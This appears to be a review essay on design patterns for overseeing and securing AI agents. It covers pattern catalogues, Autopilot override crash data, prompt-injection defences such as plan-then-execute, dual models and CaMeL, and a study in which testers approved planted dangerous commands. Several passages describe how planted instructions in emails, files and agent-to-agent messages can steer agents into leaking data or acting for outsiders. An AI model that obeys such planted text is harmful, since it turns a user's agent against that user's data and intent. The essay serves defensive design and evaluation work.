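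The tests do not show whether the structure provides the intended security. For Secure Factory, they check that the method supplying the profile receives the user's credentials, but not that it uses them. A factory that ignored the credentials and sent every private profile to everyone could pass. Cunha and Pombo acknowledge that their tests do not cover errors outside the structure.

Other researchers therefore also test whether attacks succeed. *An Advanced Approach for Choosing Security Patterns and Checking their Implementation* (2020) describes an evaluation on ten web applications with a pattern called Intercepting Validator, which inspects what users type before the application acts on it. One set of tests checks whether the pattern behaves as it should while the application runs. Another attempts two common attacks in which the intruder types commands where the application expects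 ordinary text. *A Systematic Approach to Assist Designers in Security Pattern Integration* makes a similar pair of checks on a design instead of a running application: whether the designer has included the patterns correctly, and whether weaknesses remain despite them.

A builder of agents could use both kinds of test. The first would check that every tool that can delete anything permanently goes through the approval checkpoint. The second would give the agent a document with hidden instructions to delete files by some other route, then check whether the files were deleted.

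### Why some of these experiments succeeded

Patterns and templates did best on narrow tasks. Database permissions and the security requirements of a single function are small parts of a system, and the tsunami alert system was a simple one. A bank involves many decisions that affect each other, and a catalogue has to help with at least the ones that would otherwise go wrong.

However, narrow tasks are also easier to score. Riaz and colleagues could check each answer to the healthcare tasks against a list of 35 or 110 requirements, while anyone judging a bank's design has to weigh many different strengths and weaknesses. Differences in measurement precision may therefore explain some of the contrast between the results, but probably not all of it. Relative to how much students varied, the gain in coverage in the largest template experiment was about as big as the smallest benefit that a study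 of 32 teams could be expected to detect. If the patterns had improved the bank designs that much, Yskout and colleagues would probably have noticed.

The case for automatic suggestion is stronger because the students without suggestions had examples of the same requirements in their reference material. Similarly, designers in the ubiquitous computing experiment hardly used the privacy patterns they were given. A tool for building agents could apply this by showing the entry on irreversible actions when a builder connects the agent to a file system. The suggestion would have to suit the system, since people also accept irrelevant ones. *SecuRe* (2025), a proposal for recommending security patterns automatically, gives the example of checking passwords in one central place. This works for an application that runs as a single program, but not for a blockchain, which has no centre.

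It also helped when people's work could be checked. The database method verified the design against the security policy, and Cunha and Pombo's tests told programmers when a part was missing. In the banking experiment, a student could have misunderstood a pattern and gone on to the next one without finding out. No experiment has tested these explanations separately, and all of them apply to the database method.

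People's opinions of patterns don't reliably show whether the patterns helped. Students liked the patterns in the banking experiment, where researchers could not detect a benefit, and participants also liked the database method and the templates, which did seem to help. About 80% of the students with templates viewed them favourably. The most common reason, given by 28%, was that templates are a good starting point, and another 18% said that they help with phrasing. Only 12% praised the templates' coverage or ease of use, although coverage was where the templates had the most consistent effect. People can easily tell whether a catalogue helps them get started, but they can't judge whether it made their design safer without knowing what they missed.

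Some oversight patterns resemble the tasks that went well. "Limit permissions" is nearly the same job as database authorisation, because a builder specifies what the agent may read and change, and software can check the result against a policy. An approval prompt is harder to check because its protection depends on the person who answers it. Software can check only that the prompt appears before every deletion. None of these experiments tested a safeguard that relies on someone's attention.

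## Which pattern catalogues exist for AI systems, and what evidence supports them?

Several organisations have published patterns for AI systems, and some of these patterns rely on a person's attention. Technology companies started from products, an Australian research agency mainly from published papers, and other researchers from a theory of how people and machines might divide work. Hardly any of them report measuring whether builders who use the patterns produce safer systems.

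### Patterns drawn from products

Microsoft has written patterns for eight of its 18 guidelines on interaction between people and AI, drawing on research and hundreds of examples from everyday AI products. *Pattern 9A* lets users correct the category when a system gets it wrong, for example by putting a genuine email in the spam folder. This works because the email still exists and moving it takes a second. It would not help if an agent had already sent an embarrassing reply. Designers of products that sort and recommend things get plenty of practice in correcting mistakes afterwards, but less in preventing irreversible ones.

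*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's *People + AI Guidebook*. The guidebook has six chapters of advice on topics such as explanations, user control and errors, along with design patterns, case studies, a workshop kit and a glossary. Many of the patterns pair a design to copy with one to avoid. One, for example, is to emphasise how an app will benefit its users and avoid emphasising the technology behind it.

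Google illustrates its patterns with three invented apps, for running, identifying plants and learning. By Dearden and Finlay's comparison, using invented examples makes Google's patterns closer to guidelines. An invented app can make advice easier to understand, but designers can't learn from it whether real users ignored a warning.

Yildirim and colleagues cite research in which guidelines of this kind improved users' experience of a product. That is useful evidence for most products, but user experience is a poor measure of safety, because people may enjoy using an agent more if it never interrupts them.

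### Patterns drawn from published papers

CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, has the largest collection. To compile it, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*) searched for solutions to problems of responsible AI and selected 205 academic items and 69 others, mostly from companies and governments. They wrote up each reusable solution they found as a pattern. For example, a few papers protected privacy by training a model on people's own devices, so the data never had to leave those devices, and this became the pattern Federated Learner.

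The researchers took known uses from the same material and from an additional manual search. Such a search is unlikely to find systems whose builders tried a feature and dropped it.

*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) counts 63 patterns in the collection: 24 for governance, 17 for the development process and 22 for the product. Builders cannot adopt some of the governance patterns, such as law and regulation. The catalogue broadly covers who could do what about AI risks, but someone adding safeguards to an agent will mostly need the 22 product patterns.

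A CSIRO team then wrote a catalogue specifically for agents. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) presents 18 patterns based on a review of 57 studies, with further known uses from companies' websites and documents. The pattern closest to oversight is Human Reflection, in which an agent shows its plan and reasoning to the user or another expert, who suggests changes until they are ready to approve the plan.

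The pattern's stated problem is how to capture human preferences fully and correctly, and its listed benefits include plans that suit the user better and a chance to object. The listed drawbacks are vague feedback, users who give the agent a distorted picture of the world, the agent's limited grasp of human emotions, and the overhead of extra rounds of feedback. They do not include reviewers approving plans without reading them. The known uses are a robot that asks people for help in recognising objects, a study of people and AI deliberating over decisions, and a recommendation system that follows users' changing interests. None of these descriptions includes a person stopping a dangerous plan.

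Even an attentive reviewer would miss some dangers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, a user could approve a good plan such as "Archive last year's invoices", and the agent could then archive the wrong folder.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the patterns' benefits and drawbacks are software qualities that "still require quantification". They report trying several patterns in their own research projects, but not Human Reflection.

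### An off switch and its known uses

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* is more clearly about safety. It lets users turn the AI part of a system on or off, and CSIRO compares it to a kill switch. The entry also recommends an expert who can approve or override decisions in critical situations, a way to restore the system to its state before a decision, a guard that keeps the AI within set conditions, and a channel for reporting bad decisions. A builder could install only the switch and still claim to have used the pattern.

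The problem in the entry is how to let people switch the AI on and off efficiently when they need to. CSIRO claims that users will trust the system more because they can switch off an AI they don't trust, and that they will keep their autonomy because they can override it at any time. It also warns that performance depends on the non-AI parts that take over, and that a system that has to react almost instantly may suffer if someone keeps switching the AI on and off. The entry gives no measurements of these effects.

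The pattern's known uses are Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars with human safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus with a staff member on board. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a crash analysis by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives detailed evidence of what happened when people had to use the override in Autopilot.

The analysis identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, killing 14 people. In 109 of these, investigators could calculate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of those 109, it would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of the 59 for more than ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators identified the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Drivers crashed even though they had passed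 Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design had not been sufficient to keep drivers engaged.

Other drivers apparently turned off part of the system without meaning to. In 55 of the crashes analysed in detail, the driver seems to have moved the wheel enough to stop the automatic steering while the automatic speed control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later.

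The drawbacks CSIRO lists include switching the AI on and off too often. These crashes suggest that people may also fail to use the switch when they need it, or use it without realising, which are more serious problems. The entry links to a related pattern in which a simulation predicts a risk and alerts the user, who can then switch off the AI. That might help an inattentive driver, but only if the simulation predicts the danger in time.

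The crash data show that the safety of the design depends heavily on details outside the pattern. NHTSA compared Tesla's Autopilot with other driver assistance systems that also let the driver override the automation. It found that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak checks on attention with a system that drivers could use very freely. In the other systems tested, assistance resumed after the driver adjusted the steering by hand, while in a Tesla the same action turned it off. The data do not show that an override is useless, because they leave out every occasion on which a driver took over and avoided a crash. Gaps in Tesla's data also make the overall crash rate uncertain.

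Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

In the other two known uses, Waymo's safety drivers and Baidu's staff are there to supervise the vehicle, whereas a Tesla driver using Autopilot is an ordinary motorist. The entry meets the rule of three by listing all three uses, but it doesn't mention that the switch may depend on having someone whose job is to supervise.

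### Patterns for teams of people and machines

Researchers in the Netherlands have paid more attention to the person who monitors the machine. Their "team design patterns" are small diagrams of how people and machines share work over time. In *Teaming up with information agents* (2021), a solid head represents someone doing the task, and a dotted head represents someone doing indirect work, such as monitoring. In the supervisory control pattern, the machine does the task and the person monitors it.

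Another pattern, phased autonomy, resembles AI Mode Switcher. The person starts the task manually and then chooses to hand it over to the machine. But the diagram for phased autonomy puts a handover phase between the two modes, and it shows that the person must give some attention to even a highly autonomous machine in case they have to take over again. A designer who drew Autopilot this way would have to ask what keeps the driver's attention on the road and how long a handover takes.

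*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) is the military version of this work. It requires people to make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect values such as safety, privacy or human life. They can make these decisions before a mission, when they have more time to think, or during it, when they have better information. The chapter recommends settling as much as possible in advance while allowing last-minute changes. Someone building an office agent has a similar choice between setting rules before the agent starts and having it ask for approval as it works.

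The chapter also warns against giving people decisions they lack the time or information to make. If a self-driving car unexpectedly hands back control in difficult traffic, the driver becomes a scapegoat for a badly designed system.

These patterns are valuable design advice, but they are proposed arrangements and are not presented as solutions that recurred in successful teams. van Diggelen and colleagues tried some of their methods with military users by imagining how soldiers and robots could work together on a search and rescue task. Such an exercise can expose problems early, but it doesn't measure how much control the soldiers would have in the field. *A Design Pattern Language for Hybrid Intelligent Teams* (2021) still described finding and formalising the existing patterns as future work.

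### Patterns for agents since 2025

Newer collections deal directly with agents. One, by Huang and Zhou, has 28 patterns, including Approval Gate. Another contains patterns for limiting prompt injection.

The longest list is in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, where Milosevic and Rabhi (2026) identify 46 patterns. They drew on recent AI research, standards for large business systems, and their own experience. Thirteen of the patterns are for groups in which agents and people work together, with people acting as approvers, supervisors or experts who handle exceptions.

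Milosevic and Rabhi say that a pattern should describe the consequences of applying it, but their template has no section for drawbacks or known uses. Their sample entry is ReAct, in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting. They explain why this is a good idea and cite the research paper that introduced ReAct, but they mention no disadvantages.

Unlike the others, their catalogue offers a formal way of writing down who must, may or must not do what, so that software can check a design against these rules. They demonstrate the method on a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A check there could establish that an agent never enrols a patient without a doctor's approval, but not that the doctor had read the patient's file. A single worked example is also little evidence of whether other teams could use the method.

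*Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026), a paper presented at a pattern conference, derives four patterns from how independently the AI works and whether it waits to be asked. One of them, Delegation, is for an AI that works independently once someone has given it a task. Handing over work frees people for other things, but they may stop paying attention to how the AI does it and just accept the output. The solution is to check some of the output, and to take back control and rethink the task when the results are disappointing.

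Unlike Human Reflection, Delegation centres on the reviewer's loss of attention. But Weiss does not say how much output to check. In the example, a researcher uses agents to extract information from papers. Checking a sample afterwards makes sense there because the errors can still be corrected, but it may be too late if an agent deletes files. Weiss also assumes that the user is an expert who can judge the output, and says that the patterns do not directly apply to novices.

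Weiss found few other papers on patterns for collaboration between people and AI. One is *Human-AI Interaction Patterns* (Pautasso and Xu, 2026), which Weiss says contains ten patterns. Two distinguish a "centaur", where the human drives the interaction, from a "reverse centaur", where the AI does. Most of the others concern whether the person and the AI work in turn or at the same time.

A review of this literature, *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026), argues that most collections lack a cohesive theoretical foundation. That may be true, but Weiss and the Dutch researchers have theories. They lack a record of what happened when people used their patterns, and a better theory would not supply one, just as it would not have shown Tesla how long its drivers looked away.

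Guidance from companies that sell agents has a similar gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that Anthropic emphasises what users tell the agent at the start and when the agent comes back to them, while Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business discuss people's roles but not how people behave when supervising for long periods. If the agent decides when to involve its supervisor, the supervisor may never hear about a problem the agent misses.

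*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, defines oversight as effective when it reduces the frequency and severity of harm, including harm caused by the human intervention itself. The accidental steering overrides show why harm from intervention should be counted. This definition would help catalogue authors, but none of the entries described above reports such a reduction in harm.

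### How designers used the guidance

Researchers have better evidence about how people use such guidance than about whether it works. Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 practitioners, mostly designers and product managers, on 23 teams at 14 organisations. Sixteen of them worked at Google, and all had experience with Google's guidebook, so the interviews cannot show how many designers never open such a guide.

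Participants used the guidebook to design products, but also in ways the researchers had not expected. Some used it to teach themselves about AI or as the basis of courses for colleagues. Eleven of the 23 teams made their own guides and used Google's as a benchmark. Others cited it to win arguments. One product manager said that without agreed principles, a design suggestion can look like personal preference, while one tied to a guideline is "a stronger pitch".

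That kind of authority could help a designer persuade an impatient manager to accept an approval prompt, but it could equally help a designer defend a bad idea that happens to match an entry. Participants believed the guidebook contained well-tested solutions, yet several did not know how to measure its effect on their own products. The measures they mentioned were mainly adoption, satisfaction, engagement and speed, none of which would show whether a safeguard had stopped working.

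Nearly all participants referred to the guidebook's patterns and examples, and one credited it with getting a team "from nowhere to somewhere". But many wanted examples closer to their own work. A designer of medical software asked for examples from medical imaging. Another participant noted that a voice assistant should repeat back what the user said, while a chatbot should offer several options. Most participants discovered serious problems only during testing or after launch, when changes were expensive.

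In a 2022 study, Hariharan Subramonyam and colleagues examined a different obstacle by interviewing 21 practitioners. In ordinary software development, designers specify what users will see and engineers build it, and neither group needs to know much about the other's work. This division of labour works less well for AI products because users' needs should also influence the model and its training data. Practitioners coped by improvising ways to share details that the division normally hides.

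A safeguard for an agent needs the same cooperation. A designer may draw a clear approval prompt, but an engineer has to make sure it appears before every deletion and shows exactly what the agent will delete. For this reason, Microsoft advises designers, engineers, AI specialists and managers to work on its patterns together. A catalogue written for only one of these groups is likely to leave out something another needs.

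Both studies describe an earlier generation of products. The teams in the 2023 interviews worked on applications such as recommendations, fraud detection and text prediction. None listed agents, which may act on a mistake before anyone sees it.

The XP 2026 workshop announcement *Patterns for Generative AI in Software Engineering Activities* (2026) notes that generative AI now influences everything in software development from requirements to maintenance. A designer can ask an AI tool to build a working prototype instead of handing a drawing to an engineer, which may weaken the old division of labour. It may also mean that nobody on the team has looked closely at the code behind the approval prompt.

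Corneli and Danoff (2025) show in *Patterns for a New Generation* that language models can read, write and reason with patterns in a structured template. A coding tool could therefore apply an oversight pattern for a builder who had never heard of it, much as the security templates appeared beside the sentence a student was working on. The demonstration is a proof of concept and did not test whether the resulting systems were safer. Language models could also make it very easy to produce patterns that have no known uses.

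### Catalogues with a few links

Most of these collections are catalogues, not languages. The table compares five of them.

| Collection | Entries | Drawn from | Links between entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Patterns for 8 of 18 guidelines | Product examples and research | Grouped by guideline, with some cross-references |
| Lu and colleagues | 63 by a 2023 count | Academic papers and documents from industry and government | Related patterns |
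| Liu and colleagues | 18 | Research on agents, with known uses from products and papers | Related patterns and a chart for choosing between them |
| Milosevic and Rabhi | 46 | Research, standards and experience | Related patterns, including those that an entry requires or conflicts with |
| Weiss | 4 | A theory of tensions in shared work | One pattern leads to the other three |

CSIRO stresses that its patterns are connected. In the online version of its *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, the connections are mainly between levels of an organisation and stages of development, where the output of one practice becomes the input of another. They help a company see how its efforts fit together, but don't tell a builder which safeguard to add next. Liu and colleagues state that their patterns have no specific order of use.

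The related patterns listed in Human Reflection all concern planning and the wording of prompts and responses. A builder who reads only Human Reflection and follows its links will not find Multimodal Guardrails, a pattern in the same catalogue that checks the AI model's inputs and outputs and might catch something the reviewer missed.

Weiss's four patterns come closest to a pattern language. The first, Instruction, has the user work out how to explain a task to the AI, then directs them to whichever of the other three patterns suits the task. Delegation, one of those three, assumes that the user has already worked out the explanation. The Dutch diagrams form a language in another sense, because designers can combine simple arrangements into more complicated ones. Neither collection links an approval prompt to limited permissions or reversible actions, as a language for overseeing agents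 would need to.

### Are there enough systems to learn from?

Patterns for AI agents are probably not yet well supported by evidence. Liu and colleagues published their catalogue two years after ChatGPT appeared, and many of its known uses were research prototypes. Approval points have since become common in working agents, but the XP 2026 workshop announcement describes knowledge about using generative AI in software engineering as largely ad hoc, tied to particular tools and based on personal experience. Many entries in these catalogues would be better labelled pre-patterns, like those for ubiquitous computing.

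In the meantime, pattern authors can borrow from older systems. *Video Game Interface Design Patterns to Facilitate Human-Agent Teaming*, by Sepich, Talyat and colleagues, collects 25 patterns from successful games, which have long had to help players plan, manage tasks and communicate with computer-controlled teammates. Games are a good source of ideas for showing a person what many agents are doing, but a weaker guide to caution, because players can usually start again after a fatal mistake.

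The age of a system may matter less than the quality of its records. Autopilot is informative because investigators could study videos and data logs to see what drivers did in the seconds before a crash. Agent developers could record how often people refuse a request, how long they take to decide, and how often they approve something they later have to undo. With such figures from several products, researchers could begin to distinguish the approval prompts people consider from the ones they click through, even in a young field.

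## Can a pattern guarantee a safety property?

Some patterns for AI agents come with a stronger claim than most, that a particular kind of harm cannot happen even if the model misbehaves. For example, an agent that can't send email can't leak anything by email, and no experiment is needed to show this. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply this kind of reasoning in six patterns for agents that read untrusted text, such as strangers' emails and web pages, where an outsider may have planted instructions for the agent to follow.

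Training and filters make these attacks harder, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that they can stop all of them. The six patterns are therefore designed for the case where the model obeys the outsider. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's answers must be safe too, since an answer can leak private data.

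An agent built this way can't take on every task. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and they advise building agents for specific applications instead.

### How the six patterns work

The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The builder writes a fixed list of actions, and the model only picks the one that fits the user's request. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to a customer's last order, or direct the customer to the password-change page. The model never sees the result of an action, so nothing in the result can influence it. But this also means the chatbot can't summarise what it has fetched, and the fixed list means it can't handle requests the builder did not foresee.

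Plan-then-execute lets the agent read results but requires it to choose its actions beforehand. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant with access to their email and calendar to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the assistant writes a plan to read today's entries and then send an email to John's address. If an outsider has sent the user a meeting invitation containing instructions for the assistant, those instructions cannot make it write to someone else or delete the calendar, because the plan has already fixed the recipient and the sequence of actions.

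The plan does not fix the body of the email, because the assistant writes it from what it finds in the calendar. The planted text can change the body in any way, so John might receive a false schedule or a request that the user never made. The guarantee about the recipient also depends on the task. John's address came from the user, but if the user wants to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the assistant has to find the recipients in the mailbox, where outsiders may influence the choice. The assistant also cannot change the plan once it has started, so if the calendar shows that John is away and names a deputy, the schedule still goes to John.

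Map-reduce suits tasks that involve many documents. To find this month's invoices, for example, the agent gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and may answer only yes or no. The agent then emails the matching files to the accounts department. An outsider who controls one file can get it wrongly counted as an invoice, but cannot affect how the agent treats the others. The agent cannot make judgements that require reading two files together, such as noticing that one invoice duplicates another.

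The dual model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If the agent has to email someone whose address is in a document, the quarantined model finds the address and stores it under a placeholder name. The privileged model calls the email tool with the placeholder, and ordinary software fills in the address. An instruction planted in the document therefore can't determine which tool the agent uses. It can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the privileged model won't detect the error.

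Code-then-execute replaces the plan with a short program. To send John the schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a model without tools format the entries, and emails the result. A program can contain conditions and loops, so it can handle more situations than a list of steps, as long as the model writing the program anticipates them. The outsider can still alter the body of the email.

Context minimisation protects against the user's own message, which may be malicious or include text copied from a malicious website. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount. The chatbot turns the message into a database query and then deletes the message from its context. It writes its answer from the query results, without the instruction in its context. It also loses any useful details that the query left out.

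### Ten applications

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match these patterns to ten applications. For each one, they describe what an attacker might control, then compare several designs for usefulness and security. The table lists which patterns apply and a loss or weakness that remains.

| Application | Patterns that apply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | Action-selector, plan-then-execute, map-reduce, dual model | A malicious file may end up in the wrong place |
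| Database assistant | Plan-then-execute | The agent can't judge from the results whether it has answered the question |
| Email and calendar assistant | Plan-then-execute, dual model, code-then-execute | Outsiders can alter the text of messages |
| Customer service chatbot | Action-selector, context minimisation | The chatbot refuses harmless requests that nobody foresaw |
| Booking assistant | Dual model, code-then-execute | A hotel's description can distort that hotel's rating |
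| Product recommender | Map-reduce | Someone has to choose the points of comparison in advance |
| CV screening | Map-reduce, dual model | Candidates can inflate their own ranking |
| Medicine leaflet chatbot | Context minimisation | A user can make it leave out relevant passages |
| Medical diagnosis chatbot | Context minimisation | The answer ignores anything missing from the summary of symptoms |
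| Programming assistant | Dual model | The agent sees formal descriptions of outside code, but no explanations or examples |

A pattern can apply to an application without making it safe. A file assistant that follows plan-then-execute might commit to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them, but planted text could still influence which files it moves and where. The researchers prefer to have isolated models examine the files one at a time, with strict limits on their answers. No pattern applies to all ten applications, and the researchers recommend using several together.

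They report no measurements of these designs. Their entries also lack sections for forces and known uses, but the ten cases partly make up for this because a builder can see the drawbacks of each safeguard in a setting like their own.

### What a proof covers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues claim "provable resistance" for their patterns but argue for it informally. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives proofs, with every step checked by computer, for agents that plan first and then act.

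The proofs compare an agent whose model may obey planted instructions with a reference agent whose model never does. Both agents follow the same plan under the same restrictions. The first agent counts as secure if the reference agent also has every leak it has. This definition allows for intended disclosure. For example, if Alice's assistant is supposed to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, a planted instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that an ordinary request would not.

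Now suppose that Alice's agent looks up her account number, reads an email and summarises it, and can also fetch web pages. An instruction planted in the email might make the agent leak the number through the web tool. Dongol prevents this with a "fence", software that takes the tool away as soon as the agent reads the email. By the main theorem, planted instructions add no leaks to any plan if the fence removes every tool they could make the agent call, does so by the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back.

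Some of the agents that Dongol examines can leak because they give up their email tool one step too late, after the untrusted message has arrived. A catalogue entry that was vague about this order would permit an unsafe design.

The theorem also depends on conditions that a real product may not meet. Each planted instruction must cause at most one tool call, the model must not use a secret to decide when to obey, the outsider must not be able to observe the timing of the agent's steps, and every tool call must pass through the fence. The definition of security covers only leaks, so an agent could satisfy it and still delete files on an outsider's instructions. An agent that refused every tool call would also satisfy it, so someone has to test separately whether the agent can do its job.

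Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents. Ten were secure, though most only against the particular attack in the example. Nine leaked, and the verdict on the other six depended on further assumptions, such as whether an outsider can see which requests the software refuses. The dual model pattern leaked in its basic form because the quarantined model could copy private notes into an answer that the agent then sent. A version that tracked private data stopped this leak but also blocked the honest reply.

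### What the guarantees cost

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, implements code-then-execute with two models. It also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and can check these records before every tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks with five language models, in a system where one agent delegates work to four specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are probably better at planning for data they have not seen yet. Even so, the researchers had to describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because the model writes its program before any output arrives.

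They also found that guarantees for individual agents do not extend to the group. In one test, an agent read a database containing a planted instruction, and CaMeL correctly treated the text as untrusted. The coordinating agent then included that text in a request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and followed the planted instruction, even though each agent had kept to its own rules. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels fixed the problem but reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

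On a separate set of tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with separate channels. GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. Of the two results with no successful attacks, only the one for separate channels comes with an argument for why untrusted text cannot add new actions to an agent's program.

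Measuring only task completion may make such restrictions look worse than they are. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which task completion fell by up to 30%. Those tests compared restricted agents working entirely alone with unrestricted agents that, in practice, would need a person to approve many of their actions. The paper therefore counts how many approvals each kind of agent would need. Basic restrictions on data flow cut the number by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. An agent that also took the restrictions into account when planning cut it by a factor of up to 1.9.

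Defences may interfere even less with agents' work as designs improve. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command line for agents that tracks how data moves between files and programs. Without any approval requests, it stopped every attack in the tests and completed more tasks than the other defences that did so.

### Ready-made versions

These ideas have begun to appear in tools for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced data labels and an optional quarantined model for the Agent Framework toolkit. The labels record whether data is trusted and how private it is, and the software checks them before the agent uses a sensitive tool.

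Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the labels with a user called Alex, whose agent is answering emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its replies can go only to people who were allowed to read both, and only Alex was, so the software won't let the agent answer Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could reply to him.

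GitHub has added experimental support for such labels to its command-line programming agent, though not yet for all tools. The version in Agent Framework is also experimental, and it has a risky default. If a builder forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's output as trusted and public.

Builders can also adopt a pattern's name and lose its guarantee. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) provides working code for plan-then-execute in three popular toolkits. It explains that the pattern protects the plan but not the data passed between steps, and recommends giving the agent only the tools it needs for the current step. It also describes useful variations. In one, the agent makes a new plan when a step fails. If the planning model reads the failed step's untrusted output first, planted text can influence the new plan. In another,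 each step goes to a smaller agent that chooses its own actions as it reads. Planted text can then influence those choices, and the protection comes from the limits on tools.

A supplier could truthfully describe any of these versions as "plan-then-execute" in its documentation, so a customer would have to ask what information each model receives, and when. Because programmers often make structural mistakes when implementing secure patterns, the customer would also need evidence about the finished program.

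### Checking a design and measuring people

That evidence can come from the program itself. An inspector can trace every route through the calendar assistant's program to see whether it can write to anyone but John. The answer doesn't depend on who is using the assistant or how tired they are. But to find out whether an approval prompt stops bad emails, someone has to observe people using it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) automates the inspection for agents that use CaMeL. The software translates an agent's program into a map of its possible steps and searches every path for a broken rule before the agent acts. It could check 22 of the 28 rules that CaMeL uses on a standard set of tasks. The other six depend on facts known only while the agent is running, such as who can read a shared file.

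Under one of Nikolaou and colleagues' rules, an agent that helps a company respond to computer attacks must request human approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. The software can confirm that the request always comes first. But in the plan they use as their safe example, the agent requests approval on one line and isolates the computer on the next, without checking the answer. Unless the approval tool itself halts the agent after a refusal, the agent will isolate the computer anyway, though a stricter rule could prevent this.

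Dongol's proofs show that the wording of an approval affects what an agent can do with it. If Alice approves her agent's next email without specifying the message, a planted instruction can make the agent use up her approval on a different one. Approving the exact message prevents this, because the agent can then send only that message. Both results assume she has given her approval, so they cover what the agent does with her decision but not how she reached it.

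For this reason, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a comparison of defences, classes fixed rules as deterministic, but not when they include human approval. It assigns the approver a 2% chance of rejecting a harmless action. A real approver's error rate would depend on the person, the task and the number of earlier requests.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also keep the two kinds of safeguard apart. They list user confirmation separately from their six patterns, as a good practice that every agent should follow where possible, and warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Their cases show that the same confirmation prompt can be much more useful on one device than on another, since reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant.

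Many agents will combine restrictions with approval. Agent Framework has a setting that asks the user whether to allow a blocked action. Kolluri and colleagues let the user vouch for a document instead. Once the user approves an email containing ten tasks, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. This also means that the agent may carry out ten harmful tasks if the user vouches for a malicious email.

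Fewer questions may leave people with more attention for each one. Kolluri and colleagues did not test this, because no people took part in their experiments. They counted the questions and assumed that every answer was yes.

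## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These approval rates don't measure whether people read the prompts. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. A better test is to plant a command that people should refuse and count how many refuse it.

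### One planted command

Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the words on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals.

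Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which an AI model checks proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, and let 110 through.

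Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking "yes", failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

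The decline may also have another cause. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to show the planted prompt. If it came after a set time, people who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and they were probably the least likely to read it.

### How far to trust the figures

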